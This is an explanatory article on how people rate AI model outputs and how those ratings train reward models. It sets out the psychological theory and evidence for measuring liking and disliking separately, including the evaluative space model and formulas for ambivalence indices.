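# Rating approval and disapproval of AI outputs separately

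## How people rate AI outputs, and what one number records

Companies that build chatbots and other generative AI systems ask people to judge the systems' outputs. These raters may be paid annotators or ordinary users who click a button under an answer. Their judgements help rank models and train new ones. A rater usually gives one verdict at a time: a score, a thumb up or down, or a choice between two answers. Psychologists who study attitudes have long used another method, asking people how much they like something and, separately, how much they dislike it.

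Suppose an American planning a holiday asks a chatbot what to know before renting a car in Italy. Answer A is a full page covering tolls, fuel, insurance and the restricted traffic zones in old town centres, where cameras catch visitors who drive in by mistake. But it wrongly says that a US licence is the only document the driver needs. Italy also requires an International Driving Permit or an official translation, and a driver without one risks a fine. Answer B says in two sentences to bring a licence, an International Driving Permit and a credit card, and to stay out of the restricted zones. It is entirely correct but dull.

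A rater who knows the permit rule has to place both answers on a single scale from bad to good. Answer A has most of what she hoped for, but also a mistake that could spoil the trip. Answer B is harmless but not very helpful. She could reasonably put both in the middle, and anyone reading her scores will see 50 for both.

### Four ways to collect a verdict

The example uses a bipolar scale, which runs from negative through a midpoint to positive. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, used one to collect feedback from 1,500 people talking with 21 language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Each participant typed an opening message, read up to four answers from different models, and rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100 but hid it from participants so that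 they would not anchor each score to the previous one. One argument for scores is that they can be converted into a ranking but not recovered from one. Scores also show how strongly a rater prefers one answer to another. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge two drawbacks. Scoring takes more mental effort than choosing, which adds noise to each person's ratings, and a 70 from one person is hard to compare with a 70 from another.

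Some bipolar scales label each step in words, so the wording of the middle step matters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training with human judgements, gives a five-point example in which 3 means "acceptable, but nothing special". That describes Answer B well but not Answer A, which matches part of the description of a 5 ("notably helpful") and part of the description of a 1 ("incorrect"). A rater who gives Answer A a 3 has averaged two opinions, neither of which appears in the data.

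Thumbs are simpler still, because a rater can only press up or down. Someone torn over Answer A has to pick one or press nothing, and someone bored by Answer B may well press nothing too, which leaves no rating. Companies do keep a good deal of context with each press. Google's *Feedback*, the policy page for its AI Studio tool, lists the prompt, the response, the model's settings, any feedback category the user selected and any written comment. At OpenAI, according to *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a thumb can bring the entire conversation into training. But the judgement itself has only two possible values, and according to *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026), a thumbs-up can mean different things to different people. One user may mean that the answer was correct, another that it was a pleasure to read.

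In the third format, the rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, chose this method for a public website because it doesn't require a shared grading standard, which they could not expect from a large crowd of strangers. But the choice is purely relative, so a pair of excellent answers and a pair of terrible ones can produce the same record. As Lambert notes, the chosen answer need not be correct, since the rater only had to find it better than the other one.

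Many interfaces also let raters record how much better the winner is. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues, 2025) lists well-known AI training projects whose feedback scales have from 3 to 19 points. Developers do not always use this extra detail in training. In early work on its Claude models, Anthropic used an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with an even number of points so that raters could not declare a tie. The researchers then reduced each rating to a win for one side before training on it.

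The fourth format lets voters reject both answers. On Chatbot Arena, since renamed Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and then either picks one or presses "tie" or "both are bad". In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) model a voter who perceives the two answers as having quality *q*_A and *q*_B, and has a private threshold *t* that an answer must reach to be acceptable. The voter presses "both are bad" when even the better answer falls short, that is, when max(*q*_A, *q*_B) < *t*. That vote is therefore an absolute judgement, measured against the voter's own standard. The other votes are relative, and picking a winner shows only which of the two qualities is larger.

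A tie is harder to interpret, because the voter may have meant that both answers were superb or that both were so-so. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that rating systems of this sort treat a draw as a sign that two models are equally able. Chatbot Arena's early online ranking counted each draw as both a win and a loss, which moved the two models' scores closer together.

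Developers of training data can discard these extra responses. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons, in which three to five annotators judged each pair of answers. Annotators chose one of six grades of preference, from "much better" to "slightly better" in either direction, or marked "Neither response is valid". The team removed any pair that at least one annotator marked "neither". For each remaining pair, they kept the three scores that agreed best, dropped the pair if those three diverged widely, and otherwise averaged them. Pairs whose average rounded to zero stayed in the published data, but the team did not train on them.

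None of the four formats records the difference between the two car-rental answers as the rater would explain it if asked. The "both are bad" button comes closest to adding information, because it marks a level of quality. But Chen and colleagues' model gives each answer a single quality value, and a voter could use the same click to reject Answer A for its error and Answer B for saying too little.

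### From verdicts to training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known method for training a model on judgements like these. Lambert divides it into three steps:

1. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions.
2. They collect human judgements of its outputs and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements.
3. They train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

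The reward model scores responses in place of the raters, who could never read every response a training run produces. It is typically a language model with a small extra final layer that converts the model's internal representation of a prompt and a response into one number. In the third step, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes, the language model being trained writes responses to a prompt, and the training system rates them. The system then updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. OpenAI combines several reward signals at this stage, and in one April 2025 update to GPT-4o, these included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

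If the raters gave choices, the developers still need a way to get from "A beat B" to a score for each answer. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every item a positive strength *p*, and the chance that a judge picks A over B is A's share of the combined strength, *p*_A / (*p*_A + *p*_B). An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. Writing each strength as *p* = e^*r*, so that the score *r* can be any number, positive or negative, turns this into the usual form:

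P(A beats B) = σ(*r*_A − *r*_B), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The probability that a rater prefers A to B depends only on how far A's score is above B's. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A leads by 1, and 88% when A leads by 2.

Training a reward model applies the formula in reverse, from raters' choices to scores. The model scores both answers in a pair, and the penalty is −log σ(*r*_chosen − *r*_rejected). This is about 0.31 if the chosen answer scores 1 higher than the rejected one, and about 1.31 if it scores 1 lower. Training adjusts the model to make the total penalty small over many thousands of pairs. Arena's leaderboard is based on the same formula, according to its *FAQ*, but it scores whole models instead of single answers.

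This has two consequences for the car-rental example. First, the scores have no natural zero. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the predicted percentages unchanged, so scores of 5 and 4 imply the same 73% as scores of −4 and −5. A score learned purely from choices therefore cannot separate acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. Second, the formula assigns equal scores to any two answers that split the raters evenly, so an even split between Answer A and Answer B gives the same result as a comparison of two copies of Answer B.

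Developers can also train a reward model without paired comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes one that learns from positive or negative feedback on separate conversations to predict whether a response will get a positive reaction. This restores a kind of zero point, since a response can be more likely than not to please, but the model still outputs only one number per response.

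### Asking for liking and disliking separately

The alternative uses unipolar scales, which run from none of a quality to a great deal of it. *Mixed feelings* (Schneider and Schwarz, 2017), a review of research on conflicting evaluations, gives a typical wording. The researcher asks people to think about the positive aspects of something and rate how positive their evaluation is, from "not at all positive" to "very positive". A matching question covers the negative aspects. For AI outputs, the first question gives an approval rating, which records how much the rater likes the answer, leaving aside what they dislike. The second gives a disapproval rating, which records how much the rater dislikes the answer, leaving aside what they like.

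Separate ratings distinguish two states that both fall in the middle of a bipolar scale: ambivalence, in which a person strongly approves and strongly disapproves of the same thing, and indifference, in which they feel little of either. Schneider and Schwarz explain that a person with strong feelings on both sides may choose the midpoint to do justice to each, and a person with no strong feelings has no other suitable choice. They also distinguish ambivalence from uncertainty. The rater in the example can be quite sure that Answer A is excellent on traffic zones and equally sure that it is wrong about the permit.

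Suppose she rates her approval and disapproval separately, each from 0 (not at all) to 10 (extremely). She gives Answer A an 8 on both scales and Answer B a 2 on both. The net score, approval minus disapproval, is 0 for each answer. The sum score, approval plus disapproval, is 16 for Answer A and 4 for Answer B.

| | Low disapproval | High disapproval |
|---|---|---|
| **High approval** | A clearly good answer | Answer A: ambivalence (net 0, sum 16) |
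| **Low approval** | Answer B: indifference (net 0, sum 4) | A clearly bad answer |

Psychologists call the full version of this grid, with approval on one axis and disapproval on the other, the evaluative space. A single bipolar score resembles a position on the diagonal from "clearly bad" to "clearly good". The sum score measures position on the other diagonal, from indifference to ambivalence. Both original ratings can be recovered from the sum and net scores, because approval is half of (sum + net) and disapproval is half of (sum − net).

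The sum score can add the most information when the net score is near zero. On these 0-to-10 scales, a net score of 0 is compatible with any sum from 0 to 20, while a net score of 8 limits the sum to between 8 and 12, so the sum adds little about an answer that the rater plainly likes.

The score a rater actually gives on a bipolar scale may differ from the net score, because raters may not subtract bad from good or weigh the two equally. Someone who penalizes errors heavily would put Answer A at 25 and Answer B at 50, so the single number would distinguish them. But an answer with no serious error and little merit could also get a 25.

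The value of asking raters for a separate disapproval rating depends partly on whether that rating measures anything real. Some theorists hold that liking and disliking are separable reactions, in which case the rater's 8 for approval and 8 for disapproval describe something true about her response to Answer A. If liking and disliking are opposites, her disapproval rating should be the reverse of her approval rating, and any departure from that comes from error or the wording of the questions.

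Raters must also give the two ratings consistently enough for them to be useful. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) stress in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters sometimes contradict themselves, and the sum score includes the errors in both ratings. If a rater's sum score for Answer A is 16 on Monday and 7 on Friday, it will do little to distinguish that answer from Answer B.

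## The theory that liking and disliking are separate

The evaluative space model, which the psychologists Cacioppo and Berntson introduced in *Relationship Between Attitudes and Evaluative Space* (1994), is the most developed version of the idea that liking and disliking are separable. Attitude researchers had mostly relied on bipolar scales, and so assumed that whatever makes a person like something more also makes them dislike it less. Cacioppo and Berntson argued that this is only one of several possibilities, and that psychologists should ask when the two reactions move in opposite directions rather than whether they do.

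*The Affect System Has Parallel and Integrative Processing Components* (Cacioppo, Gardner and Berntson, 1999) describes two partly distinct systems that assess a thing at the same time. One produces positivity in response to whatever is attractive about the thing, and the other produces negativity in response to whatever is threatening or unpleasant about it. Each output can range from absent to intense. The two later combine into a single leaning, with positivity pushing toward the thing and negativity pushing away from it.

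The model represents this as a surface above the evaluative space. The surface's height at each point is the resulting leaning. This height is the same for ambivalence and indifference, so a slider score of 50 could mean either.

Cacioppo and colleagues compare the arrangement to the muscles of the arm. The biceps bends the elbow and the triceps straightens it, so the forearm can only move back and forth along one line. But the brain controls the two muscles separately and can tense both at once, which is how people stiffen an arm. A limp arm and a stiff one can rest at the same angle, so an observer who measured only the angle of the elbow might wrongly conclude that the brain has a single control for it.

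### Modes of activation

Positivity and negativity can each rise, fall or stay the same, which gives nine combinations. If the two always moved in opposite directions, only three would be possible: more positive and less negative, the reverse, and no change. Cacioppo and colleagues argue that two systems would then not have needed to evolve, because a single one running from bad to good would have been enough. This argument supports separate systems only if the other six combinations occur. The model groups the combinations into modes, which the table illustrates with invented changes to the car-rental example.

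| Mode | Liking | Disliking | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal | Rises | Falls | The rater learns that a passage she took for a mistake is correct and useful |
| Uncoupled | Rises | No change | The chatbot adds good advice on parking to Answer A but leaves the permit error in place |
| Coactivation | Rises | Rises | The chatbot adds a section that is very helpful on parking but wrong about speed limits |
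| Coinhibition | Falls | Falls | The rater cancels her trip and stops caring about both the tips and the error |

The reciprocal and uncoupled modes also work in other directions. For example, disliking can rise while liking falls (reciprocal) or stays the same (uncoupled).

Cacioppo and colleagues cite morphine as a case of reciprocal activation, because it has opposite effects on the brain chemistry behind approach and withdrawal. Their example of uncoupled activation is a study by Goldstein and Strube (1994), in which students reported their positive and negative feelings at the beginning and end of three consecutive classes. When the students got exam results back, those who had scored above average felt more positive by the end of the class but no less negative, while those who had scored below average felt more negative but no less positive. For coactivation, *Negative Information Weighs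 More Heavily on the Brain* (Ito, Larsen and colleagues, 1998) cites research in which some white participants reported both strongly positive and strongly negative attitudes toward African Americans.

The classroom result is about moods, which are not quite the same as opinions of an object. A student can be pleased with a grade and anxious about something unrelated, but a rater who both likes and dislikes Answer A has two reactions to the same text.

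### Positivity offset and negativity bias

The model also holds that the two systems respond at different rates. When there is hardly anything to react to, positivity is the stronger of the two. Cacioppo and colleagues call this the positivity offset. As the input gets stronger, negativity climbs faster, which they call the negativity bias. Two straight lines are enough to show both, here with invented numbers:

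positivity = 2 + 0.5*x*

negativity = 0.5 + 0.8*x*

The variable *x* is the strength, from 0 to 10, of a thing's attractive features in the first line and of its unpleasant features in the second. The positivity offset is the difference between the starting values, 2 and 0.5. The negativity bias is the difference between the slopes, 0.8 and 0.5.

| Strength of input (*x*) | Positivity | Negativity |
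|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 6.0 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 8.5 |

The negative response starts lower but rises more steeply, so the lines cross at the difference in starting values divided by the difference in slopes, or 1.5 / 0.3 = 5.

When something has good and bad features of equal strength, positivity exceeds negativity by 0.9 if both are at 2, and negativity exceeds positivity by 0.9 if both are at 8. A dull answer like Answer B would therefore be slightly above the middle of a bipolar scale, and a mixed one like Answer A slightly below it. Cacioppo and colleagues predicted that ambivalence in general should feel more negative than positive, and report that experiments confirmed this.

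The straight lines are a simplification. The full model uses curves that flatten, so each extra unit of input adds less than the one before. Cacioppo and colleagues consider lines a reasonable approximation over a limited range, such as reactions to pictures in a laboratory.

Their explanation for the two asymmetries is evolutionary. An animal with a slight pull toward unfamiliar things will explore and find food. One whose aversion rises quickly will escape danger in time, which matters more because a missed meal is easier to recover from than a fatal injury.

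There are other explanations, at least for how people judge one another. One is that people weigh bad acts heavily because a single bad act can reveal more about someone's character than a single good one. Honest people don't cheat, but dishonest people often tell the truth. By the same reasoning, good performances should count for more when people judge ability, because a great golfer can have a bad day but a poor one can't play like a champion. But Gardner (1996) found that people gave negative information extra weight even when judging ability. She also found a positivity offset in first impressions of unfamiliar fish and insects, which politeness toward other people can hardly explain.

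### Ratings of 472 pictures

Ito, Cacioppo and Lang (1998) tested both asymmetries with 472 images from the International Affective Picture System, a collection of photographs for research on emotion. It includes cute dogs, good food, dirty dishes and much more disturbing scenes. Participants rated how positive, how negative and how arousing they found the pictures, with separate unipolar scales for positive and negative.

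The researchers used arousal as a stand-in for the strength of the input, *x* in the equations above. For the 258 pictures that people found more positive than negative, they fitted a line predicting average positivity from average arousal. For the 212 pictures that people found more negative than positive, they fitted a line predicting average negativity instead. The positivity line started higher and the negativity line was steeper, as the model predicts.

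Ito and colleagues later also found the steeper negative slope in ratings of 620 English words. *Expanding the positivity offset theory of anhedonia to the psychosis continuum* (2022) reported both effects. At zero arousal, its estimates were 5.29 for positivity and 2.89 for negativity.

The offset also shows up in ratings of plain objects. Ito and colleagues selected 36 neutral pictures of things like a plate, a hair dryer and an electrical outlet. The pictures averaged 2.10 for positivity and 1.48 for negativity on five-point scales.

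These findings are stronger evidence for the two lines than for the two systems. The analysis used only one rating per picture, positivity for the pleasant pictures and negativity for the unpleasant ones, so nobody had to feel both at once. The slope was also steeper on the negative side when the researchers used a single bipolar rating instead. A person with one internal scale that is more sensitive on its negative side could give the same answers. Comparing the slopes also assumes that arousal measures the strength of pleasant and unpleasant pictures equally well.

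A more direct test is how the two ratings of the same picture relate to each other. For the vast majority of pictures, more positivity went with less negativity, but for some the two ratings were unrelated. Cacioppo and colleagues consider these exceptions very important because a strictly bipolar theory does not allow them. But we would also expect noisy ratings to produce a few exceptions among several hundred pictures.

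Ito and colleagues then asked whether the negativity bias arises when people evaluate a picture or only when they choose how to respond. They recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 25 students watching short sequences of mostly neutral pictures. Occasionally a sequence included a pleasant picture (a red Ferrari or people on a roller coaster) or an unpleasant one (a mutilated face or a handgun pointing at the camera). The researchers matched the two kinds for rarity, arousal and distance from neutral. Earlier work had shown that one brain response, which peaks within the first second, tracks a person's actual evaluation even when the person is told to misreport it. That response was larger for the unpleasant pictures, and a second experiment confirmed the difference. The bias therefore seems to begin before people choose an answer, although the first experiment used only four emotional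 pictures.

### Bittersweet tastes and conflicted rats

Animal experiments do not depend on ratings. In *Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren*, Grill (2014) recalls how the two developed a test of whether a rat likes a taste. They implanted a tube in the rat's mouth, delivered tiny amounts of liquid, filmed its reactions and analysed the film frame by frame. Sugar makes rats stick out their tongues rhythmically and lick their paws. Quinine, which is bitter, makes them gape, shake their heads and wipe their faces.

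Berridge and Grill (1984) gave rats a mixture of sugar and quinine. Larsen, McGraw and Cacioppo (2001) report in *Can People Feel Happy and Sad at the Same Time?* that the rats alternated rapidly between vigorous movements of liking and vigorous movements of disliking. If a rat's reaction were a position on one line from pleasant to unpleasant, the bitterness should have cancelled some of the sweetness and weakened both sets of movements.

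A later experiment closely resembled the problem of the two car-rental answers. In *Modulation of Taste Affect by Hunger, Caloric Satiety, and Sensory-Specific Satiety*, Berridge (1991) gave 23 rats several liquids, including a 4% sugar solution and a "bittersweet" mixture of 7% sugar and a little quinine. Earlier preference tests had shown that rats choose these two about equally often. Plain sugar produces few or no signs of aversion, but the mixture has a bitter component that rats dislike. A researcher who saw only the choices would miss this difference and conclude that the liquids are equivalent, just as an even split between raters gives Answers A and B the same score.

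Berridge then varied how hungry the rats were. They made fewer positive movements in response to the mixture after they had eaten their fill of cereal or after he had put sweetened milk directly into their stomachs, and more after 48 hours without food. Their aversive movements did not change significantly in any condition. A full stomach made the mixture less attractive without making it more unpleasant, which is uncoupled activation in the model's terms.

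This is some of the best evidence for the theory, because the experimenter changed one reaction and left the other alone. Its implications for feelings are less clear. The alternating movements might mean that a rat feels both reactions at once, or that it switches between noticing the sweetness and the bitterness. Grill also reports that rats make the normal movements even after surgery has disconnected their forebrains from their hindbrains. Reflexes that need so little of the brain may reveal little about what a rat feels, let alone what a person would report.

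Miller (1959) studied attraction and repulsion by placing rats in runways where they expected both food and an electric shock. The rats went back and forth before finally approaching or retreating. Miller proposed that the urges to approach and to avoid both grow as the animal gets closer, but that the urge to avoid grows faster. The rat therefore advances when it is far from the food and backs away in fear when it is near, wavering around the point where the two urges are equal. The two lines above show the same relationship if closeness is the input.

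A rat with a single running total would also waver wherever that total was close to zero, so the wavering does not prove that there are two systems. The difference in slopes is better evidence, because it suggests that each urge follows its own rule.

Brain research provides stronger evidence that liking and disliking rely on separate systems. In one experiment that Cacioppo and colleagues cite, damage to rats' nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, disrupted the rewarding effects of opiates but not the unpleasant effects of withdrawal. Damage to the amygdala, a region involved in fear, reduced the unpleasant effects but not the rewarding ones. The separation is only partial, however, since stimulating reward sites in the hypothalamus tends to both encourage approach and suppress escape.

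### Why most reactions still look bipolar

In the evaluative space model, Cacioppo and colleagues expect reciprocal activation, in which liking rises as disliking falls, most of the time. They expect it to be more common than mixed reactions because it gives the clearest guide to behaviour. A person can rarely approach something and retreat from it at once, and a remembered judgement of "good" or "bad" is quick to use the next time. Cacioppo, Gardner and Berntson (1997), in *Beyond Bipolar Conceptualizations and Measures*, add that attitudes tend to become more bipolar when people deliberate about the beliefs behind them or use them to decide what to do.

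Choosing can have this effect by itself. Brehm (1956) found that after people chose between two options, they emphasized the good features of the one they had picked and the bad features of the other. The effect was strongest when the options had seemed about equally appealing beforehand. Raters who compare AI outputs also make such choices, and separate ratings might add the most when the comparison is close. If raters respond the same way, asking for approval and disapproval after the choice would make their reactions look more one-sided than they were.

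Larsen and colleagues write that the model's proponents expect coactivation to be "unpleasant, unstable, and often short-lived". The instability arises because the net reaction is liking minus disliking. Suppose liking and disliking each vary by up to 10% from moment to moment. Someone who starts at 2 on both has a net reaction that stays between −0.4 and +0.4. Someone who starts at 8 on both can swing between −1.6 and +1.6, and so may clearly favor the thing one moment and clearly disfavor it the next. An ambivalent rater could then give Answer A quite different single scores on different days without learning anything new about it.

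The theory's most prominent opponents, Russell and Carroll (1999), hold that happiness and sadness exclude each other. But proponents agree with them that people's reported feelings are bipolar much of the time.

### From separate processes to separate ratings

Even if the brain handles attraction and repulsion separately, people may not be able to report on them separately, because the two reactions might have merged by the time a person becomes aware of them. That seems to have happened in a taste study that Young ran for the doctorate he completed in 1918, which Berridge (2014) recounts in *P. T. Young and the Hedonic Control of Eating*. Young gave people mixtures of tastes and asked them to rate pleasantness and unpleasantness at the same time. Whenever one rating went up, the other went down. Young concluded that people could register the different tastes but that the pleasure and displeasure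 had blended. Berridge had reached the opposite conclusion from his experiments with rats, but writes, "I think the question is still open."

People may also answer both questions from a single feeling. Berridge's 1991 paper repeats a warning from the researcher David Booth that people's ratings of how hungry they are, how much they want to eat and how pleasant the food would be rise and fall together so closely that they may be one reaction in different words. Approval and disapproval ratings could have the same problem. A rater who feels mildly negative about an answer might choose "a little" for approval and "somewhat" for disapproval, and the two ratings would contain no more information than one.

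Cacioppo and colleagues warn against confusing the structure of what people say about their feelings with the structure of the underlying system. They use this point to defend the model against studies in which reported feelings are bipolar. By the same reasoning, evidence of two systems in rats does not show that collecting two reports is better than collecting one.

In *Valence bias arises from both positive and negative responses to ambiguous stimuli*, Pierce, Harp and colleagues (2026) showed participants surprised faces, ambiguous scenes and words such as "retreat", as well as clearly positive and clearly negative items. Participants sorted each item as positive or negative, and in separate rounds rated its positivity and its negativity from 1 to 5. In the larger of two experiments, with 402 people in the main analysis, people whose average positivity ratings for ambiguous items were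 higher gave those items only slightly lower negativity ratings. The correlation between the two ratings was −0.12, far from the −1 that perfect opposites would produce. In the smaller experiment it was −0.28.

Pierce and colleagues also looked at the lower of each person's two ratings for an item, which is high only if both are. In the larger experiment it averaged 1.99 for ambiguous items and about 1.6 for clear ones. So people do report some mixed feelings when asked, but the difference is modest. Those feelings may not always be simultaneous. Each item appeared for half a second, and the two ratings came from different rounds, so someone could have seen a surprised face as delighted the first time and alarmed the second. People who gave the separate ratings first sorted about six percentage points more of the ambiguous items as negative than people who sorted first, which suggests that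 asking for two ratings can change the overall verdict.

How much a second rating adds also depends on what people are judging. Cacioppo and colleagues describe a study by Nelson of students' feelings toward the poor and toward African Americans. The model of feelings toward the poor fitted better with separate positive and negative dimensions than with a single dimension running from negative to positive, even after Nelson allowed for errors that the two kinds of question share. A single dimension was enough for feelings toward African Americans.

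AI outputs might resemble either case, and the model cannot be used to tell which because it does not specify how often a chatbot's answer will provoke both reactions. Cacioppo and colleagues accept that if positivity and negativity always moved in opposite directions, measuring both would not improve predictions. The same reasoning applies to any batch of answers that raters find simply good or simply bad. In the experiments by Pierce and colleagues, both ratings helped predict whether people would sort ambiguous items as positive or negative. This helps explain how people reach a single verdict, but to justify the extra work for raters, the two ratings would have to predict something that the single verdict misses.

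## Scales and formulas that measure both

The oldest way to collect two ratings is to split an ordinary bipolar scale at its midpoint. In 1972 the psychologist Kalman Kaplan did this with the semantic differential, which asks people to place a thing between opposite adjectives such as "good" and "bad". He had people rate the thing on the positive half while ignoring whatever they disliked about it, and separately on the negative half while ignoring whatever they liked. Approval and disapproval ratings of AI outputs form a split scale of this kind.

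Researchers have used this split scale with small variations ever since. In *The Gradual Threshold Model of Ambivalence*, Priester and Petty (1996) told students that they might have many positive and many negative reactions to some topics and very few of either to others. Students then rated every topic for one kind of reaction, from 0 (no such thoughts or feelings) to 10 (the maximum), before rating the other kind. Half began with the negative ratings.

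The method also works by telephone, though less smoothly. Gainous (2008), in *Ambivalence about Social Welfare*, analysed a survey of 607 Florida voters in which interviewers read out policies and asked people to rate their positive feelings about each one, where 1 meant none, 2 some, 3 "generally positive feelings" and 4 extremely positive ones. After some unrelated questions, the interviewers went through the list again for negative feelings, and repeated the instructions whenever someone sounded confused. The label for 3 is a little unfortunate, because "generally positive" describes an overall leaning, which the question asks people to set aside.

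### One click on a grid

Larsen and several collaborators published a quicker instrument, the evaluative space grid, in 2009. It is a drawing of the evaluative space on which a respondent gives both ratings with a single click. *Dimensional Models*, a textbook chapter, reproduces the grid.

In the first of four studies, people rated the outcomes of gambles on the grid, and their ratings closely matched those from separate unipolar scales. In the second, people updated their position on the grid continuously as they reacted to an outcome, and the software recorded it every 100 milliseconds. Some outcomes produced only positive or only negative ratings, while others produced both at the same moment. The split scale cannot show that both reactions occurred at once, because people answer its two questions at different times.

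The last two studies compared the grid with ordinary bipolar ratings. The grid's net score correlated highly with the bipolar rating, so people's single ratings roughly amounted to liking minus disliking. The extra information from the grid is therefore mostly the sum of liking and disliking.

### Asking people whether they feel torn

Researchers can also skip the two ratings and ask about the conflict directly. Priester and Petty asked people to rate, from 0 to 10, how conflicted they felt about a topic, how indecisive they felt, and how mixed as opposed to one-sided their reactions were. The average of the three answers measures felt ambivalence, which psychologists usually call "subjective" ambivalence. They usually call a score computed from separate positive and negative ratings "objective", although those ratings are also self-reports.

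Direct questions are quick to ask, and one may be enough, but they require people to judge their own ambivalence. Gainous compares this to a doctor asking patients for the diagnosis instead of the symptoms. Someone who says "I'm torn" about a policy may have strong feelings on both sides or may not have thought about it.

Schneider and Schwarz describe a way to detect conflict without asking people about it. People see a word or picture and move a mouse to one of two buttons, "positive" or "negative", while software records the cursor's path. The path is nearly straight when people simply like or dislike something. When they both like and dislike it, the path bends toward the button they don't choose, and they take longer to decide.

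### Turning two ratings into one index

Combining separate approval and disapproval ratings into a single measure of ambivalence requires a formula. In the usual notation, *D* is the stronger (dominant) reaction and *C* is the weaker (conflicting) one, regardless of which is positive. A rater with an approval of 8 and a disapproval of 3 has *D* = 8 and *C* = 3.

Kaplan started with the total of the two reactions and subtracted the gap between them:

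(*D* + *C*) − (*D* − *C*) = 2*C*

Kaplan's index is the sum score minus the absolute value of the net score. The stronger reaction cancels out, so the index depends only on the weaker one. Someone who likes a thing moderately and dislikes it a little gets the same ambivalence score as someone who adores it and dislikes it a little.

Thompson, Zanna and Griffin (1995) thought that ambivalence should rise both when the reactions are more intense and when they are more similar in strength. They subtracted the gap from the average instead of the total:

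(*C* + *D*)/2 − (*D* − *C*) = (3*C* − *D*)/2

Each extra point on the weaker reaction raises the index by 1.5, and each extra point on the stronger one lowers it by 0.5. By 2009 this had become the most popular index.

Two other formulas treat the dominant reaction in opposite ways. Katz, Hass and their colleagues, who studied white Americans' racial attitudes, multiplied the two ratings (*C* × *D*), so a stronger dominant reaction means more ambivalence. Hass later advised against using the product. Scott adapted *C*²/*D* from earlier work on frustration. In that formula, a stronger dominant reaction means less ambivalence.

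These differences can decide the outcome of a study. Bargh and colleagues (1992) found that people were slower to judge things that scored high on Kaplan's index. Priester and Petty imagine two of those things, one with reactions of 5 and 2 and the other with 2 and 2. Kaplan's formula gives both a 4. Thompson and colleagues' formula gives 0.5 and 2, so the second is more ambivalent. Multiplying the reactions gives 10 and 4, so the first is. Whichever thing people had judged more slowly, one of these formulas would have supported the idea that ambivalence slows judgment.

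Priester and Petty wanted to choose a formula by checking which one matched the conflict people actually report. They asked 323 psychology students about topics including legal abortion, White Castle hamburgers, wall paint and the students' own mothers. Each student filled in the split scales and the questions about felt ambivalence about half an hour apart. Three patterns emerged:

- When the weaker reaction was 0 or 1 out of 10, students with a stronger dominant reaction felt less ambivalent.
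- When the weaker reaction was above 1, the strength of the dominant reaction made no detectable difference.
- Felt ambivalence rose with the weaker reaction, but each extra point added less than the one before.

None of the existing formulas produces all three. Priester and Petty therefore wrote a new one, the gradual threshold model:

5*C*^*p* − *D*^(1/*C*)

Here *p* is about 0.4, and the researcher first adds 1 to both ratings to avoid dividing by zero. Because *p* is below 1, the first term rises quickly at first and then more slowly. The exponent 1/*C* makes the second term shrink as the weaker reaction grows. If *D* is 5 after adding 1, the formula subtracts 5 when *C* is 1, about 2.2 when *C* is 2, and 1.4 when *C* is 5.

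The table applies the formulas to three people who rate both their approval and their disapproval of something from 0 to 4. The first has strong reactions of both kinds (4, 4), the second has no reaction (0, 0), and the third has one strong reaction and one weak one (4, 1). The indices have different ranges, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Index | (4, 4) | (0, 0) | (4, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
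| Kaplan: 2*C* | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Thompson and colleagues: (*C* + *D*)/2 − (*D* − *C*) | 4 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Product: *C* × *D* | 16 | 0 | 4 |
| Scott: *C*²/*D* | 4 | undefined | 0.25 |
| Gradual threshold, *p* = 0.4 | 8.1 | 4.0 | 4.4 |

Every formula gives the first person the highest ambivalence score, but they rank the other two differently. Kaplan's index and the product rate the person with a small reservation as more ambivalent than the person with no reaction, which seems right. Thompson and colleagues' index reverses that order. It also gives a 0 to someone with ratings of 3 and 1, so a 0 does not necessarily mean that the person is indifferent. Kaplan's index has a similar problem, because it gives a 0 both to someone with no reaction and to an enthusiast with ratings of 4 and 0.

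The gradual threshold model gives the person with no reaction a 4.0, almost the same score as the person at (4, 1), while the enthusiast gets a 0. It does this because Priester and Petty designed it to predict felt conflict, and people can feel undecided when they know very little. They suggest that someone who has heard one good thing about a product may suspect there are bad things still to discover, while someone who has heard 25 good things worries less. Hass objected that this is uncertainty rather than ambivalence. That distinction matters for separating Answer A from Answer B, so the model is a poor choice for that task. The two original ratings, or the net and sum scores together, distinguish all these people.

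### How well the indices predict felt ambivalence

Thompson and colleagues also compared formulas with people's reports of their own conflict. Priester and Petty report correlations of 0.40 for Thompson and colleagues' index, 0.37 for Scott's, 0.32 for Kaplan's and 0.21 for the product. In Priester and Petty's first experiment, the correlations for these four formulas ranged from 0.36 for the product to 0.44 for Thompson and colleagues' index. Priester and Petty's gradual threshold model reached 0.42, but they had built it from the same data.

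These correlations are modest. With a correlation of 0.40, the index accounts for 16% of the variation in felt ambivalence, and with 0.21, it accounts for about 4%. If both measures follow a bell curve, someone with an above-average index has about a 63% chance of also reporting above-average conflict at the higher correlation and a 57% chance at the lower one, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. An index can therefore show that one group is more conflicted than another, but it is a weak guide to whether a particular rater feels torn.

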